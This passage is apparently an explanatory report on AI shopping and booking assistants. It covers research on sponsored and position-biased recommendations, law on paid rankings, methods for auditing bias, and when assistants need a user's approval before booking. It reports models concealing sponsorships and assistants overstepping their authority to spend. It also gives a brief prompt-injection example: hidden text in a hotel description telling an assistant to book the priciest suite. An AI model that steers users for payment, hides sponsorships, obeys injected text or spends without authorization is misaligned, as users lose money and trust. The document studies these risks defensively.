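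The table request worked best, but it also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. Since that instruction nearly eliminated the problem even without a table, the experiment doesn't show how much a table helps on its own. A user who cares about more than price should also state the other criteria, for example "compare the total cost and cancellation terms of every offer, then recommend one". A table can include only the offers the app returned.

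Maier and colleagues also tested whether the size of a commission affects models' recommendations, as it does in the Lisbon formula. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80. That model seems to have responded to the mention of a sponsor but hardly at all to how much the sponsor paid. If newer models behave the same way, lowering commissions won't help much, and the safer design is to keep payment information out of the model's instructions.

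The figures on disclosure are less certain than those on recommendations. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge the answers. When Maier and colleagues gave the same answers to different judges, the share judged to conceal a sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%.

### Measuring the effect of commission

A travel company could test whether commission affects its own assistant. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes showing the same trip to the same simulated traveler twice, once with a message from a model that knows about the commission and once with a plain statement of the facts. A second model plays the traveler and rates how the message affects its view of the trip, and a fixed rule turns those ratings into a decision to accept or reject. In the main test, the message could shift the trip's perceived value by at most 5% of the traveler's budget, which would be $20 for the Lisbon user.

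When a Qwen model played the traveler, the sales message produced a net gain of 11 acceptances across 143 pairs, or 7.69 percentage points. With a Llama model, the net gain was five acceptances, or 3.50 points, which was too small to rule out chance. However, a run of 270 pairs found a statistically significant gain of 2.96 points. Liu chose travelers who were close to undecided, so the effect on all customers would probably be smaller.

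Real people can be steered much further. Liu describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose from e-books, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. Participants picked sponsored books 61.2% of the time through a conversational assistant and 22.4% through ordinary search, and most didn't notice the steering.

### Whether competition protects users

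Searching several hotel services does not always protect the user, even though a service that pushes bad rooms should lose business. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically. In its model, platforms compete by describing what they offer and can exaggerate without penalty. If the assistant believes every description, all the platforms can end up claiming a perfect match, and the assistant effectively chooses at random. For the Lisbon user, a random choice among the three offers has an expected payment of about $363, more than always choosing A or always choosing B.

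In the model, the assistant corrects for exaggeration by tracking how far each platform's past claims exceeded what the user received and discounting that platform's next claim accordingly. This works if there are enough purchases to learn from, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of platforms. On data from Amazon, discounting corrected some of the exaggeration but still left users worse off on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

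An assistant can learn very little from someone who books two hotels a year. But it can check a room's price and cancellation terms before booking, so exaggeration is mainly a problem for claims such as "quiet" or "great location". Pooling many users' experiences would also speed up learning, although Zheng and colleagues' model keeps a separate record for each user.

Competition between assistants might help more. Anthropic used Super Bowl commercials to promote Claude as ad-free, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. People can compare public policies like these, but they can't compare commissions that assistants keep hidden.

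### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. The commission's Endorsement Guides explain how the ban applies to recommendations. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. The guides aren't binding law, so the commission still has to prove deception under Section 5.

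The closest case to a paid ranking in a chat involved LendEDU, a website that compared student loans. The commission alleged in 2020 that the site presented its rankings as objective while selling positions in them, and LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle. An assistant would be doing much the same thing if it put Offer A first because of the $36 and told the user it was the best match.

European Union law deals with ranking more directly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, bans showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher position. Services that let consumers search offers from several sellers must also explain the main factors behind the ranking and their relative importance. A separate regulation requires online intermediaries to tell the businesses that sell through them how payment can affect ranking. In November 2025, the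 European Commission proposed repealing most of that regulation.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must label every ad, identify the advertiser behind it and explain how they chose who sees it. Lawmakers wrote this rule for services that publish content to the public, and it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with an assistant. It is also unclear who is responsible when an app labels an ad properly but the assistant's model drops the label, since the app's operator can say it disclosed the payment and the assistant's company can say it was never paid.

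Most of these rules allow a company to sell a higher position as long as it discloses the payment. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by forbidding companies designated as gatekeepers, such as Google and Amazon, from favoring their own services in rankings.

In 1984, the US Civil Aeronautics Board adopted similar rules for the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. Airlines owned these systems, chiefly American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo, and the systems listed their owners' flights ahead of better ones from competitors. The rules prohibited the systems from using an airline's identity to order flights and required them to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. The Department of Transportation ended the rules in 2004, after US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and travelers had begun comparing flights online.

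A similar rule for assistants would ban payment and ownership as ranking factors, setting *w* to zero in the Lisbon formula. It wouldn't stop every bias. A penalty for changing planes between airlines doesn't name any carrier, but it favors those with large networks, and a preference for "fast checkout" could favor an assistant's own payment service in the same way. Publishing the weights would at least let competitors and regulators test them.

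### The case for labeled ads

The main argument for advertising is that it funds the service for people who don't pay for it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI says ads help keep its Free and Go plans fast and reliable. A labeled ad below the answer takes some of the user's attention but doesn't change the order of the offers. For the Lisbon user, that is much better than a hidden commission that costs $25.20 on average. The ad might also show them a hotel that none of their connected services lists.

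OpenAI also lets people on the Free plan turn ads off, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. This option weakens the objection that only paying customers can avoid ads. In March 2026 the company reported, without giving figures, that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them.

Critics worry less about labeled ads than about the possibility that advertising might come to influence the answers themselves. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites an analysis of 121 randomized trials which found AI models as good as people at changing attitudes and behavior. A company that earns money from ads has a reason to use that ability on advertisers' behalf. The only audit of live chatbot ads that Pouryousef and colleagues know of found that ChatGPT keeps its ads below the response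 and separate from the text, but this finding can't rule out an influence on the answers.

Users and advertisers also have conflicting interests in where ads appear. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on answers that differed only in the position of an ad. People tended to dislike the positions that made ads most visible, and once the ads carried a sponsored label, preferences shifted toward the end of the answer. Users would therefore choose roughly the position OpenAI has chosen, while advertisers have reason to push for a more prominent one.

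Labels are also less useful when the assistant does the shopping. If a user asks it to book the best Lisbon room and sees only the one it picked, an ad below the answer comes too late to affect the purchase. An advertiser who wants that sale has to influence the assistant's choice, and a label can't make that harmless. The assistant should choose without information about who pays, and add any ads afterward.

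## Testing whether the ranking is biased

An assistant with no information about commissions can still favor a service for a bad reason. Suppose two hotel services offer the same room at the same price and on the same terms. If the assistant nearly always books through whichever comes first in its list, it has a tool-selection bias, a tendency to favor a tool for reasons unrelated to its usefulness for the request. Detecting this bias takes many bookings, because either service would be a fine choice for any single one.

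### Five tools that do the same job

In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test from RapidAPI, an online marketplace of services that other programs can call. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests for each group, and the researchers removed by hand any that suited one tool better than the others. Each model then handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that every tool appeared once in every position, which gave 500 choices per group.

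A model with no bias would choose each tool a fifth of the time. To measure how far a model departs from this, take the gap between each tool's share and an equal share, ignore the sign, add up the gaps and halve the total. With *K* tools:

bias = ½ × Σ |share of each tool − 1/*K*|

Suppose a model chooses among five tools 100 times, picking one tool 60 times and the other four 10 times each. The first tool's share is 0.40 above the equal share of 0.20, and each of the others is 0.10 below it. These gaps add up to 0.80, and the score is half of that, 0.40. This means 40 of the 100 choices would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. With five tools, the highest possible score is 0.80, which occurs when a model always picks the same one.

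The researchers calculated position bias the same way, using positions in the list instead of tools. A model that always picked the first tool would have a tool bias of zero, because the rotation puts each tool first equally often, but its position bias would be 0.80. The combined score is the average of the two biases.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
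| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The combined scores understate the bias. A model that chose the same tool every time, wherever it appeared, would score 0.80 on one measure and zero on the other, for an average of 0.40. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek came close to that average.

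Position mattered most when no tool in a group stood out. Five of the seven models also tended to favor the same tools, and in one group some tools got ten times as many calls as others. A developer whose tool is rarely called by one assistant may therefore have the same problem with most of them.

### Why models prefer one tool to another

Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven features that might predict how often the models chose a tool, including the tool's age and the length of its description. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the wording of the requests. This link was clear for Qwen and Gemini but weak for GPT-4.1 mini. Promotional words such as "efficient" had little consistent effect. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

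Editing the descriptions gave stronger evidence that they matter. When the researchers replaced the most popular tool's description with random text, about 42% of Gemini's choices moved to different tools. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34%. In some groups those two tools traded places, while in others almost nothing changed. Scrambling the names had smaller and less predictable effects. But scrambling the names, descriptions and input details of every tool made the choices more lopsided, so withholding information from a model doesn't make it neutral.

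Repeated exposure during training can also create a preference. The researchers trained a small Qwen model further on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text that kept mentioning one language-detection tool. The tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% it would have under an equal split. Nearly all of the gain came in the first third of the training. A famous booking site could have a similar advantage because so much of the web mentions it, but the experiment didn't test this.

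The proposed remedy is to have a small model remove the tools that can't handle the request, then have the software pick one of the rest at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test on 1,000 requests, the small model almost never let through an unsuitable tool, but it dropped about one suitable tool in nine, and nearly one in four when only two tools were suitable. A tool dropped at this step can't be picked, so an auditor should check the small model for bias too.

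### A simulated shop

Real offers differ in price and quality, which makes bias harder to isolate. To deal with this, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. The model saw a page with eight products in two rows and had to buy one for a customer with no particular requirements. In each trial, the researchers randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, as well as which products carried badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". This let them estimate the effect of each factor separately.

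They reported these effects as coefficients. A positive coefficient means the feature makes the model more likely to choose a product, and a negative one means the opposite. The feature multiplies the odds of selection by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for being in the top row was 1.224, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. Moving it to the top row makes those odds 3.4 to 9, or a 27% chance.

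The table applies the same conversion to other features. Each figure is the new chance of selection for a product that started at 10%.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the second row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
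| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would, but they favored the top row far too much. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller whose product moved up a row could more than double its price and keep the same chance of a sale. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only 17%.

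With no instruction to favor sponsors, the models slightly penalized products with a sponsored badge but treated the shop's own endorsement badge as strong evidence of quality. Payment can therefore also influence the ranking through endorsements, because a hotel service could put an "Overall Pick" badge on the room that earns it the most.

A connected app usually returns text instead of a picture of a web page, so the researchers repeated the test with a plain list. Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose a product when it was listed first as when it was listed eighth. GPT-4.1 also favored first place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favored third. A developer who wanted to exploit position would need a different order for each assistant.

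Telling the models to ignore position reduced the top row's advantage on the web page but didn't remove it. The advantage fell from 3.5 times the odds to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1. Adding that the customer was price-sensitive helped more, bringing both down to about 1.8 and removing most of the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge. Maier and colleagues similarly found that, with sponsored flights, naming a criterion worked better than asking for independent advice. Models seem to rely on position and badges partly because the request gives them little else to base a choice on.

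Sellers can also take advantage of wording. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title in each category without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but some made a large one. A new title for a desk pad raised its share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The same title raised the desk pad's share by about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by a statistically insignificant 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

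These preferences can also change without warning. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which slightly disfavored the top row, with the final version, which favored it. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although the products were the same. The top-row advantage in Gemini 2.5 Flash then grew from 1.4 times the odds to 1.9 between August and late September 2025, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

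### Tests on newer models

Every model in the BiasBusters table dates from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure how biased a current assistant is. Besbes and colleagues extended the shop experiment to three models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found position effects that differed by model, a penalty for sponsored products and a bonus for endorsed ones.

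Newer models can also reason for longer before they choose, which seems to reduce position bias. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers across 7,000 sessions. The models looked at more products than people did, but were least likely to inspect those in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choice mainly when they used less reasoning effort. A company that tests its assistant at the highest reasoning setting but gives free users a lower one could therefore miss most of the bias.

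The newsletter Latent Space surveyed which products current models, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, recommend in 161 categories. In 28 categories, every model had the same dominant first choice. Recommendations also changed greatly between generations of models from the same company. These changes are evidence that recommendations are still unstable, but the survey can't establish bias, because a product that every model recommends may be the best one.

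Research on wording has relied more on older models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran 113,472 trials, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model. They showed the model two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase shows how much the added sentence is worth.

This method reveals differences that counting choices would miss. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with an added sentence nearly every time, whether the sentence was "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" or a neutral statement of fact. But the neutral sentence offset a price increase of only 2%, while the best-seller claim offset 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. "Recommended by audio experts" offset 19.8%. Sellers can also gain an advantage by rewording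 the same fact. GPT-4o chose a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" until the first cost 22.3% more. The same rewording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

If the best-seller claim worked equally well on hotels, it would be worth about $46 on the $360 Offer A. This figure is only an illustration, because Buecheler and colleagues tested headphones and coffee machines and list travel as untested.

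### When equal shares are the wrong target

BiasBusters treats equal shares as fair, which makes sense only if the tools are interchangeable. The researchers checked that all five tools in a group could answer each request. But two weather services can both answer a question about Lisbon even if one is slower or less accurate, and a model that favored the better one would get a worse bias score.

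The score can be misleading, as the three Lisbon offers show. For a user with a 10% chance of cancelling, Offer B is the best choice, and an assistant that recommended it every time would score 0.67, the maximum for three services. An assistant that chose at random would score close to zero but send a third of these users to Offer C, the worst of the three. The score measures only how uneven the choices are, so an auditor has to check separately whether there was a good reason for them.

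When two services are identical, an assistant that always picks the same one harms the other service but not the user, though users may lose later if the other service goes out of business and the survivor raises its prices. When the services differ, a biased choice can cost the user money right away. *BIASBUSTERS* measures the first kind of harm. A better test for the second is to include an offer that is clearly the best and count how often the model fails to choose it. In the shop experiment, when one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical listings, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 28.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

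Users may not be worse off when their choices are steered. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes this point about the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which a conversational assistant got many more people to pick sponsored books. The researchers found that participants who had used the assistant were not significantly less likely than others to prefer keeping their book to taking a dollar. This is a crude test of satisfaction, but the result is a reason to measure whether users end up worse off as well as what the model picks.

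Choosing at random each time can inconvenience users. Someone who books four trips a year through four randomly chosen services has to learn four sets of cancellation rules, leaves card details with four companies, and may never earn a loyalty discount. They may also wonder why the same question gets different answers. The assistant can avoid most of this by choosing at random once per user and keeping that choice. Identical services still get equal shares across many users. The assistant should compare the services again whenever their prices or terms differ, because they are then no longer interchangeable. If it shows every offer, it only needs to randomize the order of tied offers.

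### An audit that others can repeat

An audit of the Lisbon ranking should start with three made-up offers identical in price, terms and quality, so any consistent preference among them is bias. The auditor changes one thing at a time and records both the service the assistant chose and its position.

| Change | Keep the same | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put the services in all six possible orders | Names, descriptions, prices and terms | One position wins more than a third of the time |
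| Replace brand names with neutral ones | Order, descriptions, prices and terms | A service loses its lead when its name disappears |
| Reword a description without changing the facts | Order, names, prices and terms | The new wording attracts more choices |
| Raise one offer's price in small steps | Order, names, descriptions and terms | The offer keeps winning after it has become more expensive |

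Recording each product's position matters because averages can hide a bias. Buecheler and colleagues found that a small Llama model chose the first of two products about 97% of the time. With the order balanced, each product won about half the time, so the model appeared to have no preference even though its choices depended almost entirely on position. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) notes that models also favor certain labels, so labels such as "Option 1" need shuffling separately.

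If the ranking changes when the brand names are hidden, the original ranking may have reflected a brand's fame, or it may have reflected a real difference, such as one service often canceling bookings. To find out which, the auditor can add the relevant fact, here the cancellation rate, to every description and test again. If the model still ranks the famous service first despite its worse record, the preference is unjustified.

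The next test restores the real prices and terms. Offer C should never rank first, regardless of the order or wording. Offer B should rank first when the user says the trip might not happen, and Offer A when the user is certain to travel. An assistant that compares advertised prices, for example, could pass every test that uses identical offers and still fail this one.

For tests of wording, University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* advises keeping the request and the competing products fixed, repeating the runs and reporting the difference from the original text. Many runs are needed because chance alone produces uneven shares. An assistant that picked among five tools at random would typically score about 0.08 on the BiasBusters measure after 100 choices and about 0.04 after 500. In the Lisbon audit, with 300 runs of each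 version, an offer's share would have to change by roughly 7.5 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 runs, about 4 points would be enough. Spreading those runs over many cities and budgets is better than repeating one request, which might suit one service.

The auditor should test the assistant that people actually use, with its normal instructions and reasoning setting. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording a model's instructions changed which tools it favored, so results from the bare model may not carry over. The instructions may also change the assistant's role. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Wadi and Ma varied whom a shopping agent worked for, and an auditor could likewise compare a buyer's assistant with a shop's.

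The company should rerun the audit on every model update before it reaches users. It should also rerun the audit regularly, say once a month, because the preferences of Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted within two months while its name stayed the same. Publishing the requests, the offers and the raw choices would let a hotel service that suspects unfair treatment repeat the test itself. But the company should keep some requests private so that neither it nor the sellers can tune their systems to the published ones.

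## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

A fair ranking can put the best Lisbon room at the top of the list, but the user asked the assistant to find a room, not to book one. Asking permission for every step would be tedious, but never asking could cost the user money. Whether the assistant should ask depends on what the user could lose from each action.

### Actions and their commit points

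| Action | Example | Commit point |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching for hotels | None |
| Drafting or filling a cart | Selecting Offer B and entering the guest's name | None until checkout |
| Reversible change | Saving a hotel to a wish list | None |
| Booking with free cancellation | Offer B, $372 | When the service accepts the booking, although the user can still get out of it for free until the deadline |
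| Booking with a cancellation fee or no refund | Offer A, $360 | When the service accepts the booking |
| Purchase | A pair of running shoes | When the order and the charge go through |
| Subscription | A weekly meal kit | At sign-up, which also commits the user to later charges until they cancel |

The assistant can usually do everything in the first three rows without asking. If it asked before each of 20 hotel searches, and each question took 20 seconds, the user would spend almost seven minutes approving steps that cost nothing.

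Reading can still expose private information. Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) describes a connection that lets Google's assistant read a user's accounts but not "move, manage or invest" any money. That limit protects the money, but the user may also not want the assistant to share the account figures. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a web page that offers to check someone's tax credit if the assistant puts their Social Security number in the link. Opening the link would reveal the number to the site, even though the assistant was only looking something up.

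Among reversible changes, OpenAI prefers those the assistant can undo itself to those the user has to undo. An assistant that can cancel a hotel room in one step poses less risk than one that can book the room but leaves the user to find the cancellation page.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic has the simplest rule, which is that Claude checks with the user before it books or buys anything. The rule also applies to reservations, so it covers restaurant tables and free-cancellation rooms, for which the user may pay nothing at first.

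OpenAI lets users choose how often ChatGPT asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, though not every account or app has all of them:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading information or changing anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it asks only before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it makes low-risk changes without asking.
- **Allow all actions:** it asks for no further approval.

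OpenAI lists purchases among the actions that may need additional review, so ChatGPT should normally ask someone on the third setting before it buys anything. But the company says only that higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied". The fourth setting isn't available for a whole account, but OpenAI may offer it for a single app, so a user could in principle let a shopping app buy things without a confirmation prompt.

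OpenAI has a firmer rule for trading shares and other assets through a plugin. The user must explicitly confirm each transaction separately on a screen that the financial provider controls, and a saved permission can't replace that confirmation. A user selling $50 of shares is therefore more clearly assured of being asked first than one booking a $372 hotel room.

According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT requires confirmation before it changes anything in an outside service, but a company's administrators can choose looser settings, including one under which ChatGPT asks only before important or potentially sensitive actions.

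Google's public wording is vaguer. A senior director for Chrome said that auto browse, which operates websites for the user, asks for confirmation "before completing some sensitive tasks", but she didn't say which ones (Hindustan Times, *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic AI machine*). According to Google's documentation, a separate feature that operates apps on Android phones leaves the final step of a transaction to the user (reported in Le Goff, *Pixel 10 : Gemini prépare les courses à l'écran*). Google has more reason to be specific now that Gemini's task mode can pay by card in the United States (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

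Microsoft bases its rule on the technical type of the request. According to its developer guide for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant, agents asked the user before sending data to an outside service as of November 2025. The user could choose "always allow" for requests that fetch information, but normally had to approve each request to create, change or delete something.

A service's developer could change either default with one setting. Microsoft advised developers to keep asking users each time before any action with side effects, but a hotel company could ignore this advice and offer "always allow" on its booking tool.

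Anthropic's rule is the clearest guide to what a user can expect, because it lists the actions that need approval and lists no exceptions. The other companies' rules depend on settings, a developer's choices or an unpublished list of sensitive tasks. All of these rules are promises, and none comes with figures on how often the assistant asks for approval when it should.

### Staying within the user's authority

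OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* required the assistant and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy" covering what the assistant may do, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The assistant had to stay within that scope even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest.

In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to go ahead and book flights, a hotel and ground transportation for a business trip to London. The assistant first repeats the plan, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour time limit, and asks whether to start, so that one approval covers the whole trip.

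This saves the user several interruptions, but they approve the trip before the assistant has chosen a hotel. They can correct the dates or the budget, but they can't tell whether the hotel will be on the wrong side of the city. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude would check again once it had a particular room to book.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent. The revision gives clearer guidance on authorization, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). It also changes the requirement to control side effects, which include spending money, from a fixed rule to a default that the user can override.

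Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted that change but reported that, according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only explicit instructions can override defaults of this type. A user can tell the assistant not to worry about a cancellation fee, but the assistant shouldn't infer that permission from the user's relaxed tone.

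Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. Good character may help Claude in situations that nobody anticipated. But users can't predict from it whether Claude will ask before making a charge, so the plain rule about bookings is still necessary.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, and its models don't yet follow it fully, so a model may not ask before it buys something. It is safer for the software around the model to hold each order until the user approves it, because the model can't skip a step that the software controls.

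### Why ask at all

The assistant may have misread the request. Le Goff reports that when a journalist at Android Authority, a technology site, asked Gemini to reorder a coffee he had bought before, it added the entire past order to his cart. One trial can't establish how often this happens, but the mistake is easy to make because "the same coffee as last time" and "the same order as last time" differ by one word. The user may also have made a mistake, such as typing the wrong date or leaving out a "not".

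The offer may have changed since the user saw it. A room that cost $372 during the search may cost $391 at checkout, or its cancellation terms may have changed from a full refund to a partial one.

Text from outside may have misled the assistant. Language models follow instructions in the content they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog. In an attack called prompt injection, a hotel description could contain a hidden instruction to book the most expensive suite.

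Finally, only the user can decide to spend the money. "Find me two nights in a Lisbon hotel for under $400" gives the assistant permission to look for rooms within that limit, but not to spend the $400. Even an assistant that never made a mistake would need the user's approval to book one.

### What a question is worth

The cost of misreading is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of bookings wrong, and a wrong booking is useless to the user. For a non-refundable room at $360, the average loss is 0.02 × $360 = $7.20 per booking. At $20 an hour, a 20-second confirmation costs about 11 cents of the user's time. If the user catches every error, confirming saves about 65 times what it costs.

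Better models won't change this result soon, because asking for approval remains worthwhile until the error rate falls to about one booking in 3,240.

For a freely cancellable room, however, asking takes more of the user's time than it saves. If a mistake takes ten minutes to undo, it costs $3.33 of the user's time, and at a 2% error rate the average is about 7 cents per booking. Asking costs 11 cents. The value of the user's time doesn't affect which is lower, because both costs are entirely time. Asking takes 20 seconds per booking, while undoing mistakes takes an average of 12.

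These figures assume that the user spots every error in the confirmation. If they spot only half, the question before the non-refundable booking is worth $3.60, and if they spot one in ten, it is worth 72 cents, still well above the 11 cents it costs to ask. For a $20 takeaway meal, the question is worth 40 cents if the user spots every error, but only 10 cents if they spot a quarter, slightly less than it costs. Asking more questions can also cause users to miss more errors, because users who approve too many requests stop reading them.

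The 7-cent figure for the cancellable room also assumes that the user notices the mistake before free cancellation ends. Someone who never opens the receipt may discover the wrong date at the hotel desk. If one wrong booking in 20 goes unnoticed until the deadline has passed, the average cost of errors rises from 7 cents to about 44 cents, and asking for approval becomes worthwhile again. The break-even point is about one unnoticed mistake in 166 wrong bookings.

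So if users check their receipts promptly, the harm from errors doesn't by itself justify asking before booking a cancellable room. The other reasons for asking may still justify it.

Software can compare the final price and terms with those the user saw, and ask only if something is different. The possibility that an offer might change therefore doesn't justify asking every time.

Misleading text is a stronger reason to ask the user first. The 2% error rate doesn't apply to an attack, because the attacker chooses the mistake and can repeat it with every assistant that reads the page. The page that misled the assistant may also be where it read that the room is cancellable.

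Whether the assistant should ask depends on what the user has authorized. If the user asked only for a list of rooms, the assistant should ask before booking Offer B, because the user hasn't agreed to a $372 charge that they must pay unless they remember to cancel. But if the user has seen the price and terms and replies "Book Offer B", that reply is the confirmation. Provided nothing has changed, asking again would only add another check for misreading, which in this case would cause more trouble than it prevents.

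### The labels on tools

To apply these rules, the assistant must know what a tool does before using it. Since March 2025, MCP has let apps attach four optional labels to each tool. The table is based on the Model Context Protocol blog's explanation of these labels.

| Label | Meaning | Assumed when the label is missing | How an assistant might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation |
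| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | Yes | Treat the results with suspicion |

A hotel search would be labeled read-only, so the assistant could run it freely. "Place order" would not, and it usually shouldn't be labeled idempotent either, because an assistant that retried after a dropped connection might book two rooms. If an action has no labels, the assistant should assume the worst and ask for approval.

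The labels fit shopping poorly because none of them covers spending money. The closest is "destructive", but companies define it differently. The MCP blog contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so an honest developer could label a booking tool as not destructive because it adds a reservation and deletes nothing. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* applies the label to tools whose results can be irreversible or hard to reverse, which would include a non-refundable booking.

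A single label also has to cover everything the tool might do. The same booking tool can reserve a room with free cancellation or one with no refund, so the assistant has to read the terms of each offer.

An even bigger problem is that the app's developer writes the labels. A dishonest developer could label an order tool as read-only, and a careless one could do the same by accident. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an assistant could use a label it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the designers called every label a hint and required assistants to distrust it unless it comes from a trusted app.

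Many apps supply no labels, and assistants vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. Most also trust an app simply because the user installed it. But a user who installs a hotel app has probably decided that they like the hotels, and hasn't inspected the app's tool labels.

An assistant can still use labels safely if a label alone can add a confirmation but never remove one. If an unfamiliar app labels a tool as destructive, the assistant should ask the user, since a false warning wastes only a few seconds. If the app labels a tool as read-only, the assistant should skip the question only when the assistant's maker has tested the tool or has another good reason to trust the app.

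The assistant's software can also require approval whenever it releases a payment, however the app labels the action. This doesn't help when the app already has the user's card on file, as booking sites often do, because the app can charge the card without requesting payment details. The assistant's maker needs to identify booking tools that can do this when it reviews the app.

Apps can also add their own check. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide tells developers to require human confirmation for irreversible operations. For example, a hotel app that showed its own checkout page before a non-refundable booking would protect the user even if the assistant failed to ask.

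### Hard cases

The new Model Spec includes an example in which a user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby and tells the assistant to "put in the order if it's under $20." The assistant has seen an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. In OpenAI's preferred response, which Mowshowitz quotes, the assistant finds a restaurant but asks whether to add a note about the allergy before ordering. OpenAI marks placing the order without raising the allergy as a mistake.

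Without the allergy, the user has given clear authority to spend up to $20. They have also decided that a quick dinner matters more than checking the details, which is a reasonable choice about their own $20. The assistant should place the order if the full price, including delivery, is below the limit and nothing important is missing. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude would still check first. That takes the user a few seconds and might catch a wrong address, but it will annoy someone who has just said to go ahead.

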